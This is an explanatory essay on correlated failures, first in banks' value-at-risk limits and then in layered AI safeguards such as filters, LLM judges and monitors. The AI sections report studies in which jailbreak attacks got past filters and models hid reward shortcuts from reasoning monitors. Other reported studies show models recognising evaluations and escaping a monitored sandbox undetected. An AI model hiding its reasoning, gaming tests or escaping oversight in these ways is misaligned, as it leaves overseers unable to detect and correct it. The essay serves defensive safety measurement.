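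If the product in brackets is 1 or less, the desk doesn't have to sell anything.

| Share of limit in use beforehand | Volatility rises by half | Volatility doubles | Volatility triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 17% |
| 60% | 0 | 17% | 44% |
| 80% | 17% | 38% | 58% |

Suppose 20 desks at different banks are in the same situation. Together they sell $2 billion of bonds, and the price falls by 2%. Each desk loses $10 million on the $500 million it still owns. The fall also raises the banks' volatility estimates. If they rise by another 20%, each desk's VaR is nearly $12 million again, and it must sell another $73 million. The selling continues until a central bank or buyers without such limits step in.

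The selling can spread to unrelated markets through the firm-wide limit. If the bond desks' VaR jumps, the whole firm may exceed its limit, and headquarters may tell the share and currency desks to sell as well. Suppose two markets respond to unrelated news, each with a daily volatility of 1%. If forced selling adds a shared price movement with a volatility of 1%, the correlation between the markets rises from zero to 0.5, and if the shared movement has a volatility of 2%, the correlation rises to 0.8. Each market's total volatility also rises, to 1.4% in the first case and 2.2% in the second, which pushes more desks over their limits.

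### Endogenous risk

In *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013) call the volatility that the financial system adds to the effect of news "endogenous risk". In their model, financial institutions maximize expected profit but must keep their VaR within their capital, while other investors buy more as prices fall. An institution at its limit can hold assets worth its capital divided by its VaR per dollar of assets. With a VaR of 4% of assets, $1 billion of capital supports $25 billion of assets. If VaR rises to 6%, the same capital supports only $16.7 billion, so the institution must sell a third of its assets. Any losses during the sale reduce its capital and force it to sell more.

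How much the institutions trade depends on how volatile they expect prices to be, and their trading affects volatility. The model solves for the level at which expected and actual volatility match. When institutions have plenty of capital, they absorb shocks, and prices are less volatile than the news alone would make them. As their capital shrinks, volatility climbs steeply, because they now sell when prices fall instead of buying.

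Zigrand, Shin and Danielsson (2010), in *Risk Appetite and Endogenous Risk*, show that returns become correlated even when the underlying shocks to each asset are independent. The correlation is low while institutions have ample capital and rises as they lose it. This is a problem for a bank that estimates its diversification credit from calm years, since correlations in those years are low partly because other banks have room to trade.

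Other models give similar results. Gârleanu and Pedersen's *Liquidity and Risk Management* finds that tighter risk management makes assets harder to sell, which tightens risk management further. Basak and Shapiro's *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001) finds that traders managing VaR amplify volatility in falling markets and dampen it in rising ones.

None of this shows how large the effect is at real banks. Danielsson and colleagues calibrated their model only roughly, to resemble fairly risky shares. Before the crisis, Jorion looked for signs that VaR systems were making banks trade alike and found none. Correlations between banks' trading revenues were low, and the revenues had not become more volatile after 1998. But his quarterly data, which ended in 2003, could easily miss a few days of forced selling.

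The theory doesn't justify abolishing limits either, because without them institutions might enter a crisis with much larger positions. A model by Danielsson and Zigrand (2008) suggests that risk-sensitive rules can lower the risk of a systemic crisis but make prices more volatile and more correlated.

### Treasury desks in March 2020

In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, mutual funds and foreign central banks rushed to sell US government bonds (Treasuries) to raise cash. Prices fell sharply, although investors normally buy Treasuries in a crisis. Banks' trading desks reduced their own holdings rather than buying what others were selling.

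In *Risk-averse Dealers in a Risk-free Market*, Li, Petrasek and Tian (2025) used daily supervisory data on 18 Treasury desks at ten large banks from 2015 to March 2023. The desks used about 30% of their VaR limits on average, but in March 2020 the average approached 100%. On 13 March, the last trading day before the Federal Reserve announced emergency purchases, usage ranged from 15% to 108% across desks.

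Desks closer to their limits cut their positions more. Li and colleagues report that when a desk's limit usage doubles, its net holding of securities a week later is 5.8% smaller than it would otherwise have been, or almost 10% smaller if derivatives are included. These figures are somewhat too high because they treat an increase of one in the natural logarithm of usage as a doubling. An exact doubling gives about 70% of each figure, or 4% instead of 5.8%. Most of the effect comes from periods when a desk's usage is in the top quarter of its own recent range, as one would expect if limits cause the cuts.

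A desk near its limit might also be selling because its bank is short of capital. To check this, Li and colleagues compared Treasury desks at the same bank on the same day and found similar results. They also studied changes in the limits of a bank's other desks, which affected how much of their own limits the Treasury desks were using. The effect on positions estimated this way was several times larger, which suggests that pressure can pass from one market to another inside a bank. However, the larger estimate is less convincing because a bank that has become more cautious might tell its Treasury desk to sell whether or not the limit requires it.

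The Federal Reserve began buying $40 billion to $75 billion of Treasuries a day on 16 March. Banks closer to their limits sold more to it and accepted lower prices. For each doubling of limit usage, the price was lower by 0.8 cents per $100 of face value, or 2.1 cents for bonds with more than ten years to run. Longer bonds add more to VaR, so selling them frees more of a desk's limit. These price concessions were small, but the effect on clients was larger. A doubling of usage went with a 15% drop in what banks bought from clients, just when those clients most wanted to sell.

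Banks that sold more bonds to the Federal Reserve then bought more from their clients, including bonds the Federal Reserve wasn't buying. Selling had freed room under their limits. This is good evidence that the limits had been restraining them, although it comes from one market and mostly from one month.

### What low average use does not guarantee

The median desk in Bräuning and colleagues' data uses only about a quarter of its limit, so volatility would have to quadruple before the desk had to sell. This protects the market as well as the bank, because a desk with room to spare can buy when others are selling.

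Average usage in ordinary months is a poor guide to the desks that matter in a crisis. In more than 5% of monthly observations, a desk was using over two-thirds of its limit, enough that a 50% rise in volatility would have put it in breach. Usage also rises at many desks at once when markets become volatile. Average usage at the Treasury desks roughly tripled in March 2020, even though some banks raised their limits.

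The bank can also breach its firm-wide limit before any desk breaches its own. The ten-desk bank has a firm-wide limit of $43.6 million. If every desk is using 25% of its limit and the correlation is 0.1, the firm's VaR is $10.9 million. If volatility then triples and the correlation rises to 0.8, each desk is at 75% of its limit and has no obligation to sell, but the firm's VaR is $67.9 million, 56% over its limit.

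Banks also adjust limits slowly. Bräuning and colleagues find that desks' limits stayed the same in 84% of months, and increases were about as common as cuts. When limits change, they often change across a whole bank, and factors common to all of a bank's desks in a given month explain about a third of the variation.

Banks tend to raise limits for some desks by cutting them for others. Bräuning and colleagues studied what happened when competitors closed desks. If one bank stops trading municipal bonds, for instance, the business becomes more profitable for the banks that remain. After a fairly large set of closures (one standard deviation), the other banks raised their limits in that asset class by about 15% and cut those in other asset classes by about 14%. A bank can't shift limits this way when all its businesses need more room at once.

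### Choices on the day

Suppose the ten-desk bank finds itself at $67.9 million. It can force desks to reduce their positions, raise the limit, or hedge centrally.

The bank can force every desk to reduce its positions. If all desks sell the same share, each must sell 36% to bring the firm back to $43.6 million. This reduces the bank's risk without relying on hedges, but it locks in losses and adds to the selling that caused the problem. The first sellers get the best prices, so each bank has a reason to sell before the others. A reduction that is prudent for one bank can therefore hurt them all, as may have happened to the quantitative funds in August 2007.

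Forced reductions can support the market when a desk has bet on a fall, because the desk reduces its risk by buying. In 2007 Goldman Sachs's mortgage traders had bet on a fall in subprime mortgage securities and were making large profits, but the volatility that made them money also increased their VaR. Executives demanded cuts of as much as 50%, according to a press account quoted in Felix Salmon's *VaR*. One trader complained that it was "the wrong price" to close the positions, but was overruled. The bank gave up some of the profit it would have made by waiting.

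If the bank raises the limit, it can keep its positions and go on buying from clients, often on good terms. Li and colleagues find that desks closer to their limits earn more on new trades for each dollar of VaR, which suggests that room under a limit is most valuable when it is scarce. But if prices keep falling, the bank loses more than its board agreed to risk. The limit also stops restraining traders if they expect an increase whenever they reach it.

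Goldman's forecast VaR exceeded its firm-wide limit 16 times in the first half of 2020, and the bank temporarily raised the limit in the second quarter, according to *Goldman breached VAR limit 16 times in H1*. These breaches don't count as exceptions, which are days when losses exceed VaR. Among the Treasury desks, limit increases generally came after VaR had risen and were too small to offset the rise. US rules require written procedures, an analysis justifying any increase and an independent review of that analysis. A bank that decides in advance who can approve a temporary increase, and for how long, is more likely to have one in place before its desks sell positions.

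Changing the VaR model has the same effect as raising the limit but is harder for the board to notice. In January 2012, the JPMorgan Chase office behind the London Whale losses exceeded its VaR limit four days in a row. It then adopted a new model that appeared to halve its VaR, according to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*. The bank later found it had implemented the model incorrectly and went back to the old one. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said a breach was meant to start a conversation rather than an automatic sale. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)* recounts that Senate investigators found few records of anyone asking whether the strategy made sense.

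Stress-test losses can help a bank choose between cutting positions and raising the VaR limit. If VaR has risen only because markets are more volatile, the desks' losses in a fixed scenario will be about the same as before. If those losses are still within the bank's stress limit, and the bank can fund the positions for as long as it might have to hold them, it can reasonably raise the VaR limit for a time. If the losses exceed the stress limit, the bank should cut positions, starting with those it could sell without moving prices much.

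Headquarters can hedge centrally by leaving the desks' positions alone and taking an offsetting position for the whole firm, as the treasurer does in Dresel and colleagues' simulation. If an index has a correlation of 0.8 with the firm's results, selling enough of it to have a VaR of $39 million reduces the firm's VaR from $67.9 million to $43.5 million. If the correlation then drops to 0.5, the firm's VaR rises to $59 million. Selling an index still pushes prices down, but the index may be much easier to trade than the desks' holdings.

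In 2007 some of the firms that avoided large losses used central hedges of this kind, which the Senior Supervisors Group calls "macro overlay" positions. Senior managers approved them after talking to the businesses and risk staff, so the hedges reflected the firm's combined exposure.

A central hedge is much more useful if the bank buys it before its desks approach their limits. The supervisors found that the chance to hedge mortgage risk at a reasonable price had passed by the second quarter of 2007, before the worst of the turmoil. Other firms bought protection from specialist bond insurers, but those insurers had guaranteed so many similar securities that they became less able to pay as the protection became more valuable.

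The supervisors also reported that some of the firms' managers cautioned against concluding too much from hedges that had worked in a single episode. Other managers worried that business lines would feel less responsible for their risks if headquarters hedged them. Charging each business for its share of the hedge would reduce that problem. Firms that hedged effectively did something similar with the businesses that held assets for packaging into CDOs. They made these businesses count the cost of hedging in their results or required the businesses' sponsors to bear more of the risk.

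### Warning signs

A bank can watch for many desks nearing their limits at once with three figures it should already have: the number of desks above a set share of their limits, the average correlation between desks' results, and the firm's VaR as a share of the sum of its desks' VaRs. The table shows how these figures might change at the ten-desk bank as a crisis develops.

| | Calm | Volatility doubled | Volatility tripled |
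|---|---|---|---|
| Desks using over two-thirds of their limit | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Average correlation between desks | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Firm's VaR as a share of summed desk VaRs | 44% | 61% | 91% |
| Firm's VaR as a share of its limit | 25% | 70% | 156% |

In the middle column, the firm has already used 70% of its limit, although every desk is at half its own limit and a manager who looked only at the desks would see nothing wrong. The other two figures show that diversification is shrinking.

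Two-thirds of the limit is a sensible threshold for counting desks because a desk above it would breach its limit if volatility rose by half. At a bank with 70 desks, data from Bräuning and colleagues suggest that about four would be above the threshold in an ordinary month, so 15 or 20 would be unusual. The bank should also check whether those desks would be selling the same assets.

The average correlation between desks' results can react within weeks if the bank uses a short window, but it will be noisy. With 20 days of results, the correlation between two desks typically has a sampling error of more than 0.2, and averaging across pairs removes only part of that error.

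The ratio of the firm's VaR to the sum of its desks' VaRs doesn't change if volatility rises equally at every desk, so it helps distinguish a loss of diversification from a general rise in volatility. But it also rises when one desk grows much larger than the rest, which is a different problem. If the bank calculates VaR from a year or more of past prices, the ratio will rise late. A second version based on the past month or two would react sooner. One firm told supervisors in 2007 that a 95% VaR with a fast-adjusting volatility estimate was a useful early warning, since losses exceed it often enough to prompt questions before a crisis.

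Li and colleagues combined the Treasury desks' limit usage into one index, weighting each desk by its share of trading with clients. The Treasury market was less liquid when the index was higher, especially on the worst days, even after they controlled for bond-market volatility. They compared the index with liquidity on the same day, so their results don't show how much warning it would give. A single bank can't see other banks' limits, so it could calculate such an index only for its own desks.

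## Testing whether AI safeguards fail together

AI developers also rely on several imperfect safeguards and hope that they will not all fail at once. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system causing harm, such as safety training, a filter on requests or answers, or a monitor that watches what the system does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on training, safeguards that act while the model is answering, monitoring after release and trusted access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in 2025 that safeguards were improving but that every system it had tested could still be bypassed in some way (*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*).

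Suppose a filter on requests and a filter on answers each miss 5% of harmful cases. If their failures are independent, both filters miss 0.25% of cases, or one in 400. A developer who claims this extra protection is doing what a bank does when it takes a diversification credit, because the claim assumes that the filters tend to fail on different cases. If the failures have a correlation of 0.5, both filters miss about 2.6% of cases, about ten times as many.

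### Correlation between failures

The correlation in this example is phi (φ), the ordinary correlation applied to two yes-or-no results. For each case, a tester records 1 if a safeguard fails and 0 if it works, then calculates the correlation between the two safeguards' lists. The joint failure rate is the share of cases in which every safeguard in a set fails at once. For two safeguards with failure rates p₁ and p₂, it is:

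joint failure rate = p₁p₂ + φ × √( p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) )

| φ, with each safeguard missing 5% | Both miss | Chance that the second misses if the first does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

φ can be low even when one safeguard misses every case the other misses, if their failure rates are very different. Suppose one safeguard misses 1% of cases and another misses 20%, including all of that 1%. They fail together on 1% of cases, five times the rate expected if their failures were independent, but φ is only 0.20. With three or more safeguards, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all of them fail together, so the tester has to count joint failures directly.

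### From independent programs to language models

One way to make critical software more reliable is to have separate people write several versions from the same specification, in the hope that a mistake in one will not appear in the others. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this with 27 independently written programs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, as Ghanem (2026) recounts in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*.

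Eckhardt and Lee had already shown in 1985 that failures could coincide without any copying, because some inputs are hard for every system. Suppose 10% of cases are hard, and each of two safeguards misses 41% of the hard cases and 1% of the easy ones. Each then misses 5% overall. Even if their failures are independent within each group, both miss 1.7% of all cases, nearly seven times the 0.25% expected if their failures were independent across all cases. The correlation between their failures (φ) is 0.30.

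Language models also seem to fail together. Ghanem cites two studies from 2026 that repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents and found that the agents often failed together. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as the models grow more capable, and that models which share more mistakes are worse at overseeing one another. Kim and colleagues found that when two models from different companies both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer more than half the time.

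This matters because developers often use one model to check another. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this as typical for AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands or browsing the web.

### Seven safeguards around one model

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026; first released in August 2026 and later revised) measured how seven safeguards fail. Two were filters that examine the wording of a request, and two were probes that read the model's internal activity. The other three were a separate "guard" model that classifies requests and answers, an added instruction encouraging the model to refuse, and a method that takes a vote among answers to slightly altered copies of the request.

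The researchers placed the safeguards around Vicuna, a small open model from 2023, and tested them with 100 harmful requests and an automated attack that adapted to each safeguard. They ran every test three times. With no safeguard, 74% of attempts succeeded. The guard model reduced the success rate to 3% and the voting method reduced it to 65%, but the other five safeguards left it between 72% and 75%.

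Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that exclude the guard model, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the model twice with no safeguard, the two sets of results had an average φ of 0.62. No pair exceeded that level by more than 0.03, which is well within measurement error, so although the safeguards' failures were far from independent, the study could not show that any two safeguards shared a particular flaw.

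Multiplying failure rates would have been badly misleading here. If six safeguards do nothing and the attack succeeds 74% of the time against each, multiplying gives a combined success rate of 16%. The useless safeguards would appear to cut the success rate by more than three-quarters, because the calculation counts the model's own refusals six times.

A more careful estimate counts only the requests on which every safeguard failed when tested separately. The table compares this estimate with the result of attacking six safeguards together. It leaves out the guard model, which was so effective that the others could add little. The second column shows the same test on Llama 2, another small model from 2023, which refuses harmful requests more readily.

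| Share of attempts that succeeded | Vicuna | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 74% | 15% |
| Best single safeguard of the six | 65% | 5.3% |
| Six together, estimated from separate tests | 47% | 1.3% |
| Six together, measured | 57% | 6.3% |

On Vicuna, the six safeguards together worked better than the best one alone, but the improvement was less than half of that expected from the separate tests. On Llama 2, they worked no better than the best one alone. Four pairs tested on Vicuna also worked no better than the stronger safeguard in each pair.

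The safeguards also made Vicuna much less useful. Without them, it refused 8% of a set of harmless requests. With all seven, it refused 83%, compared with the 60% expected from tests of each safeguard separately. On a second set of harmless requests, it refused 99.5%. Adding more safeguards may eventually make a product unusable, which is a worse outcome than the loss of some profit at a bank that refuses all diversification credit.

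### Rules and AI judges

An agent's actions can do damage directly, so some developers use "gates" that approve or block each action before it runs. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested five gates on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of them dangerous enough to block. One gate was a list of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text, and the other four were language models acting as judges. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the gates, so the results apply to these collections of actions and not to a determined attacker.

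| Gates, with their separate miss rates | Both or all miss, if independent | Both or all miss, measured |
|---|---|---|
| Rules (13.4%) and one judge (10.5%) | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges (10.5% each) | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and all four judges | 0.0004% | 0.36% |

The two judges have a φ of 0.43. The last row shows how quickly the error from assuming independence grows as safeguards are added. Multiplying all five miss rates predicts one joint failure in about 280,000 dangerous actions, but there were two in 560. Two events give only a rough estimate of the joint failure rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04% to 1.3%. Even the bottom of that range is more than 100 times the predicted rate.

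Yang also converts joint failure rates into an equivalent number of independent safeguards. The two judges in the table are worth 1.32, because a single miss rate of 10.5% raised to the power 1.32 gives their joint miss rate of 5.2%. By a stricter count, which treats an action referred to a human as a miss, any two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 independent safeguards and all four only 1.65. The rules and one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1. Adding a judge from another company, the Chinese developer DeepSeek, made little difference, as its pairs with the other judges were worth 1.26 to 1.34.

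A safeguard's own miss rate was also a poor guide to how many more dangerous actions it caught when added to other safeguards. Yang took each of the four possible groups of three judges and added either the rules or the remaining judge. By the same strict count, the rules caught a total of 86 dangerous actions that the groups had missed, while the fourth judge caught 22. An extra pack of rules cut the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

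Yang does not conclude that rules and judges are independent, because the data were too imprecise to meet the standard for independence that the study set before collecting most of the judges' results. On a collection of risky commands from another research team, where every gate missed most cases, the rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. The rules were also weak outside the areas they were written for, missing 53% of dangerous actions in one of the three original collections, compared with about 6% in the other two.

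### Difficult cases as a shared factor

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured the difficulty of each harmful request by how often it succeeded against Vicuna with no safeguard. When they adjusted for difficulty, the average φ among the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounted for 71% of the correlation.

Case difficulty acts much like a shared market factor, which can explain why two desks lose money together but doesn't reduce the losses. Even if two safeguards fail together only because some cases are hard, they still fail together, so a developer needs the φ of 0.585, not 0.171, to estimate the joint failure rate.

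The smaller figure helps the developer decide what to change. If two filters share a specific flaw, the developer can fix it or replace one of the filters. If they fail together only because the same cases are hard for both, adding another filter will help only if it handles those cases better, as the fixed rules apparently did with many of the actions that Yang's judges misjudged.

The correlation also depends on how many cases are hard. The next table uses the earlier example, in which each safeguard misses 41% of hard cases and 1% of easy ones.

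| Share of cases that are hard | Each misses | Both miss | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1.7% | 0.30 |
| 50% | 21% | 8.4% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 41% | 16.8% | 0 |

As hard cases become more common, φ falls to zero while the joint failure rate rises tenfold. A developer who tracked only φ would think the safeguards were becoming more diverse. The joint failure rate is therefore more important to report.

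The 71% figure also does not hold across models and attacks. Difficulty accounted for only 34% of the correlation on Llama 2, and for 48% with a second kind of attack on Vicuna. Yang's estimates for the AI judges ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on which other gates defined a hard case and whether referring an action to a human counted as a miss. Unlike a bank, which can look up how far the share market fell, a developer has to infer difficulty from other systems' failures, and the estimate changes with the systems chosen.

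### Do alignment techniques share weaknesses?

Both studies tested existing safeguards against harms that are fairly easy to recognise. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) is about whether alignment techniques fail together. These techniques are meant to make a model's behaviour safe, including in systems much more capable than today's. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail together.

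Dung and Mai compare seven techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail:

- developers being unwilling to accept the cost or loss of performance
- very large or sudden gains in AI capability
- models that pretend early in training to share their developers' goals
- AI systems colluding with one another
- narrow training that unexpectedly makes a model behave badly in general
- tasks that are as hard to check as to do
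- models applying their safety training in dangerous ways in new situations

The table shows how many of these conditions their summary marks as a problem for each technique.

| Technique | How it is meant to work | Conditions marked as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Training rewards answers that people prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another model judges the answers by written principles | 6 |
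| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue in front of a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change internal patterns linked to traits such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but has no goals of its own | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker models, and the results train a stronger one | 2 |

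The first three fit easily into how companies already train models, but they share five of the seven weaknesses, so Dung and Mai argue that relying on them together is risky. The last two share fewer weaknesses with the rest but would be expensive or produce less capable systems. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering. In their table, the only weakness these two share is that safety training may carry over badly to new situations.

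The argument gives developers a sensible reason to favour techniques that work in different ways, but it is weak evidence of how often techniques would fail together. The table's entries are judgements rather than measurements, as Dung and Mai acknowledge, and some are inconsistent. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but mark it as safe from both in the table.

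Two techniques that share a weakness can still fail separately. Suppose there is a 20% chance that models learn to deceive early in training, and that each technique can fail only if this happens, and then half the time. Each has a 10% chance of failing. If their failures are independent once deception has appeared, the chance that both fail is 5%, compared with 1% if their failures were fully independent and 10% if they always failed together.

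Dung and Mai's choice of conditions probably makes the overlap look larger, because they concentrate on general weaknesses that could affect many techniques and leave out those specific to one. They also leave out monitoring, safety testing and outside controls, although they consider these promising additions because they work differently. Some of the seven techniques are alternatives rather than layers, since debate and iterated amplification assume that models are trained differently from how companies train them now.

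### Possible common causes

Shared training data or a shared base model could make several safeguards fail together. Buying a monitor from a different company may not solve this, because companies train on much of the same public text. Ghanem suggests measuring the overlap directly, by comparing how often a monitor misses flaws from the model it checks with how often it misses similar flaws from an unrelated source. If it misses 20% of the first and 10% of the second, the ratio is 2. A fixed rule or a mathematical proof doesn't learn from the same data, so it can be a more independent check on the kinds of mistake it covers.

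A single training change can also weaken a monitor. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that penalised a model for taking shortcuts. The penalty accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning, which monitors can read for signs of trouble. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer relying on the written reasoning could have believed the training was working while the monitor was becoming less reliable.

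Greater capability may weaken every monitor that depends on written reasoning. The Chinese news site Ifeng reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and found it could solve, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could do this with problems that would take about six minutes. If a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, two monitors that read the same text will both have less evidence.

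Models that recognise tests can make every safeguard look better than it is. In an AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model behaves more safely when it suspects a test, the developer may underestimate the failure rates of its training, filters and monitors at the same time. Similarly, traders who know a bank's stress scenario can arrange their positions to do well in it.

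Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In one of their tests, a monitor checked a model's actions in a simulated computer environment that the model was not supposed to leave. Ifeng reports that when Mythos 5.2 tried to escape, it succeeded without triggering an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. However, this was the least protected of the test environments, AISI had turned off the model's other protections, and the monitor could not read the model's reasoning.

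The same test shows how to combine two safeguards without assuming independence. Mythos 5.2 refused the task in 64% of runs. If it made an attempt in each of the other 36%, both its refusal and the monitored environment failed in 0.36 × 45%, or about 16% of runs. Multiplying is correct here because the 45% covers only cases in which the model didn't refuse, whereas multiplying by a failure rate measured on all cases would wrongly assume independence.

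One common cause can put a floor under the joint failure rate, however many safeguards a developer adds. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, gives a formula for this. If a common cause arises in a share γ of cases and the safeguards are otherwise independent, then:

joint failure rate ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × (product of the separate failure rates)

Suppose a faulty update disables every safeguard in 1% of cases, and each safeguard otherwise independently misses 5%. Two safeguards both fail in about 1.25% of cases. With ten safeguards, the rate is still 1%, although multiplying their individual failure rates would give less than one in a trillion. The developer can then lower the rate much further only by reducing the chance of a faulty update or by adding a safeguard that the update doesn't affect.

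### Applying the banks' methods

Just as a bank applies one stress scenario to all its desks, a developer can test every safeguard on the same cases under one difficult set of conditions. The conditions might be a new version of the model, a subject the filters have rarely processed, or only the cases that were hardest for earlier versions. The third of Yang's original collections worked like this kind of stress test because it covered areas, such as cloud computing, that the rules were not written for.

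The developer should then test the safeguards together, in the order they will run. This is especially important if one safeguard changes what another receives. Alotaibi and Ahmed's estimates from separate tests were too optimistic about both harmful requests and unnecessary refusals. They also recommend running every case with no safeguards. On 800 shared inputs, two of their safeguards blocked nothing and had a φ of 1 with each other. Without the no-safeguard runs, that φ would have looked like evidence of a shared flaw.

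For each stress, the developer can report the joint failure rate and the number of cases behind it. As with trading desks that have never had exceptions on the same day, a record with no joint failures is weak evidence. No joint failures in 560 independent cases is consistent with a rate as high as 3/560, or 0.54%, more than twice the 0.25% expected from two independent filters that each fail 5% of the time. To support a claim of 0.25%, the developer would need about 1,200 cases without a joint failure.

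Until such a test exists, the developer should not assume that safeguards fail independently. Eslamimehr points out that the joint failure rate can't exceed the failure rate of the best single safeguard. For two filters that each miss 5%, the developer would claim a joint miss rate of 5%, much as a cautious bank makes its desk limits add up to no more than the firm's limit. This claim is safe only if the best safeguard works as well in the full set as it does alone. On Llama 2, the six safeguards together did slightly worse than the best one alone, though the difference could be due to chance.

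A developer with some evidence of diversity could take partial credit for it by averaging the figures with and without diversification, as the Basel rules do. For the two filters, the average of 0.25% and 5% is about 2.6%. When the failure rates are equal, this is the same as assuming a φ of 0.5, which is slightly more cautious than the 0.43 between Yang's two judges but too low for some of the pairs around Vicuna.

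These results also go out of date, as a bank's correlations do when traders change their positions. Yang found that in 50 of 112 batches, the company running one of the judges supplied a different model version from the one requested. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of this was a field in the log. A developer should record the version of each safeguard tested and repeat the test when any of them changes.

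### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

An AI developer has no equivalent of a bank's daily record of each desk's profits and losses, because a harmful case that every safeguard misses may go unnoticed. The developer therefore depends on test cases with known answers and on a human or automated judge to assess the results. Alotaibi and Ahmed's automated judge gave different verdicts in 4.7% of pairs of repeated judgements. In a sample weighted towards the hardest answers, it counted 402 of 618 as harmful, while a human counted 494. However, a developer can repeat a test thousands of times, which a bank can't do with a crisis like 2008.

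Attackers also look for gaps that safeguards share, whereas even severe market moves aren't chosen to defeat a bank's limits. A failure rate therefore depends on who is attacking. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the guard model that let through 3% of the first kind of attack let through 19% of the second, which used only about a thirtieth as many attempts per request. Even if each attempt has only an independent 0.25% chance of getting past every safeguard, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

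Trading losses can be added up in dollars, but a leaked password, a deleted database and help with a biological weapon have no common unit. A joint failure rate counts each as one case, just as a bank counts exceptions regardless of size. A developer can reduce this problem by reporting separate rates for different kinds of harm and setting much stricter limits for the worst. But some harms are irreversible, and no reserve would cover them.

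The best safeguards are the hardest to assess for correlation, because they rarely fail. On Llama 2, the guard model let through about 1% of attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared its failures across three pairs of repeated runs, and φ was −0.01, −0.01 and 0.70. If two safeguards each miss one case in 1,000 and φ is 0.05, they fail together about 50 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Even so, a test of 10,000 harmful cases would more likely than not contain no joint failure. Extreme losses at banks are also rare, but banks can apply price changes from past crises to their current positions. Alotaibi and Ahmed call measuring correlation between effective safeguards an open problem.
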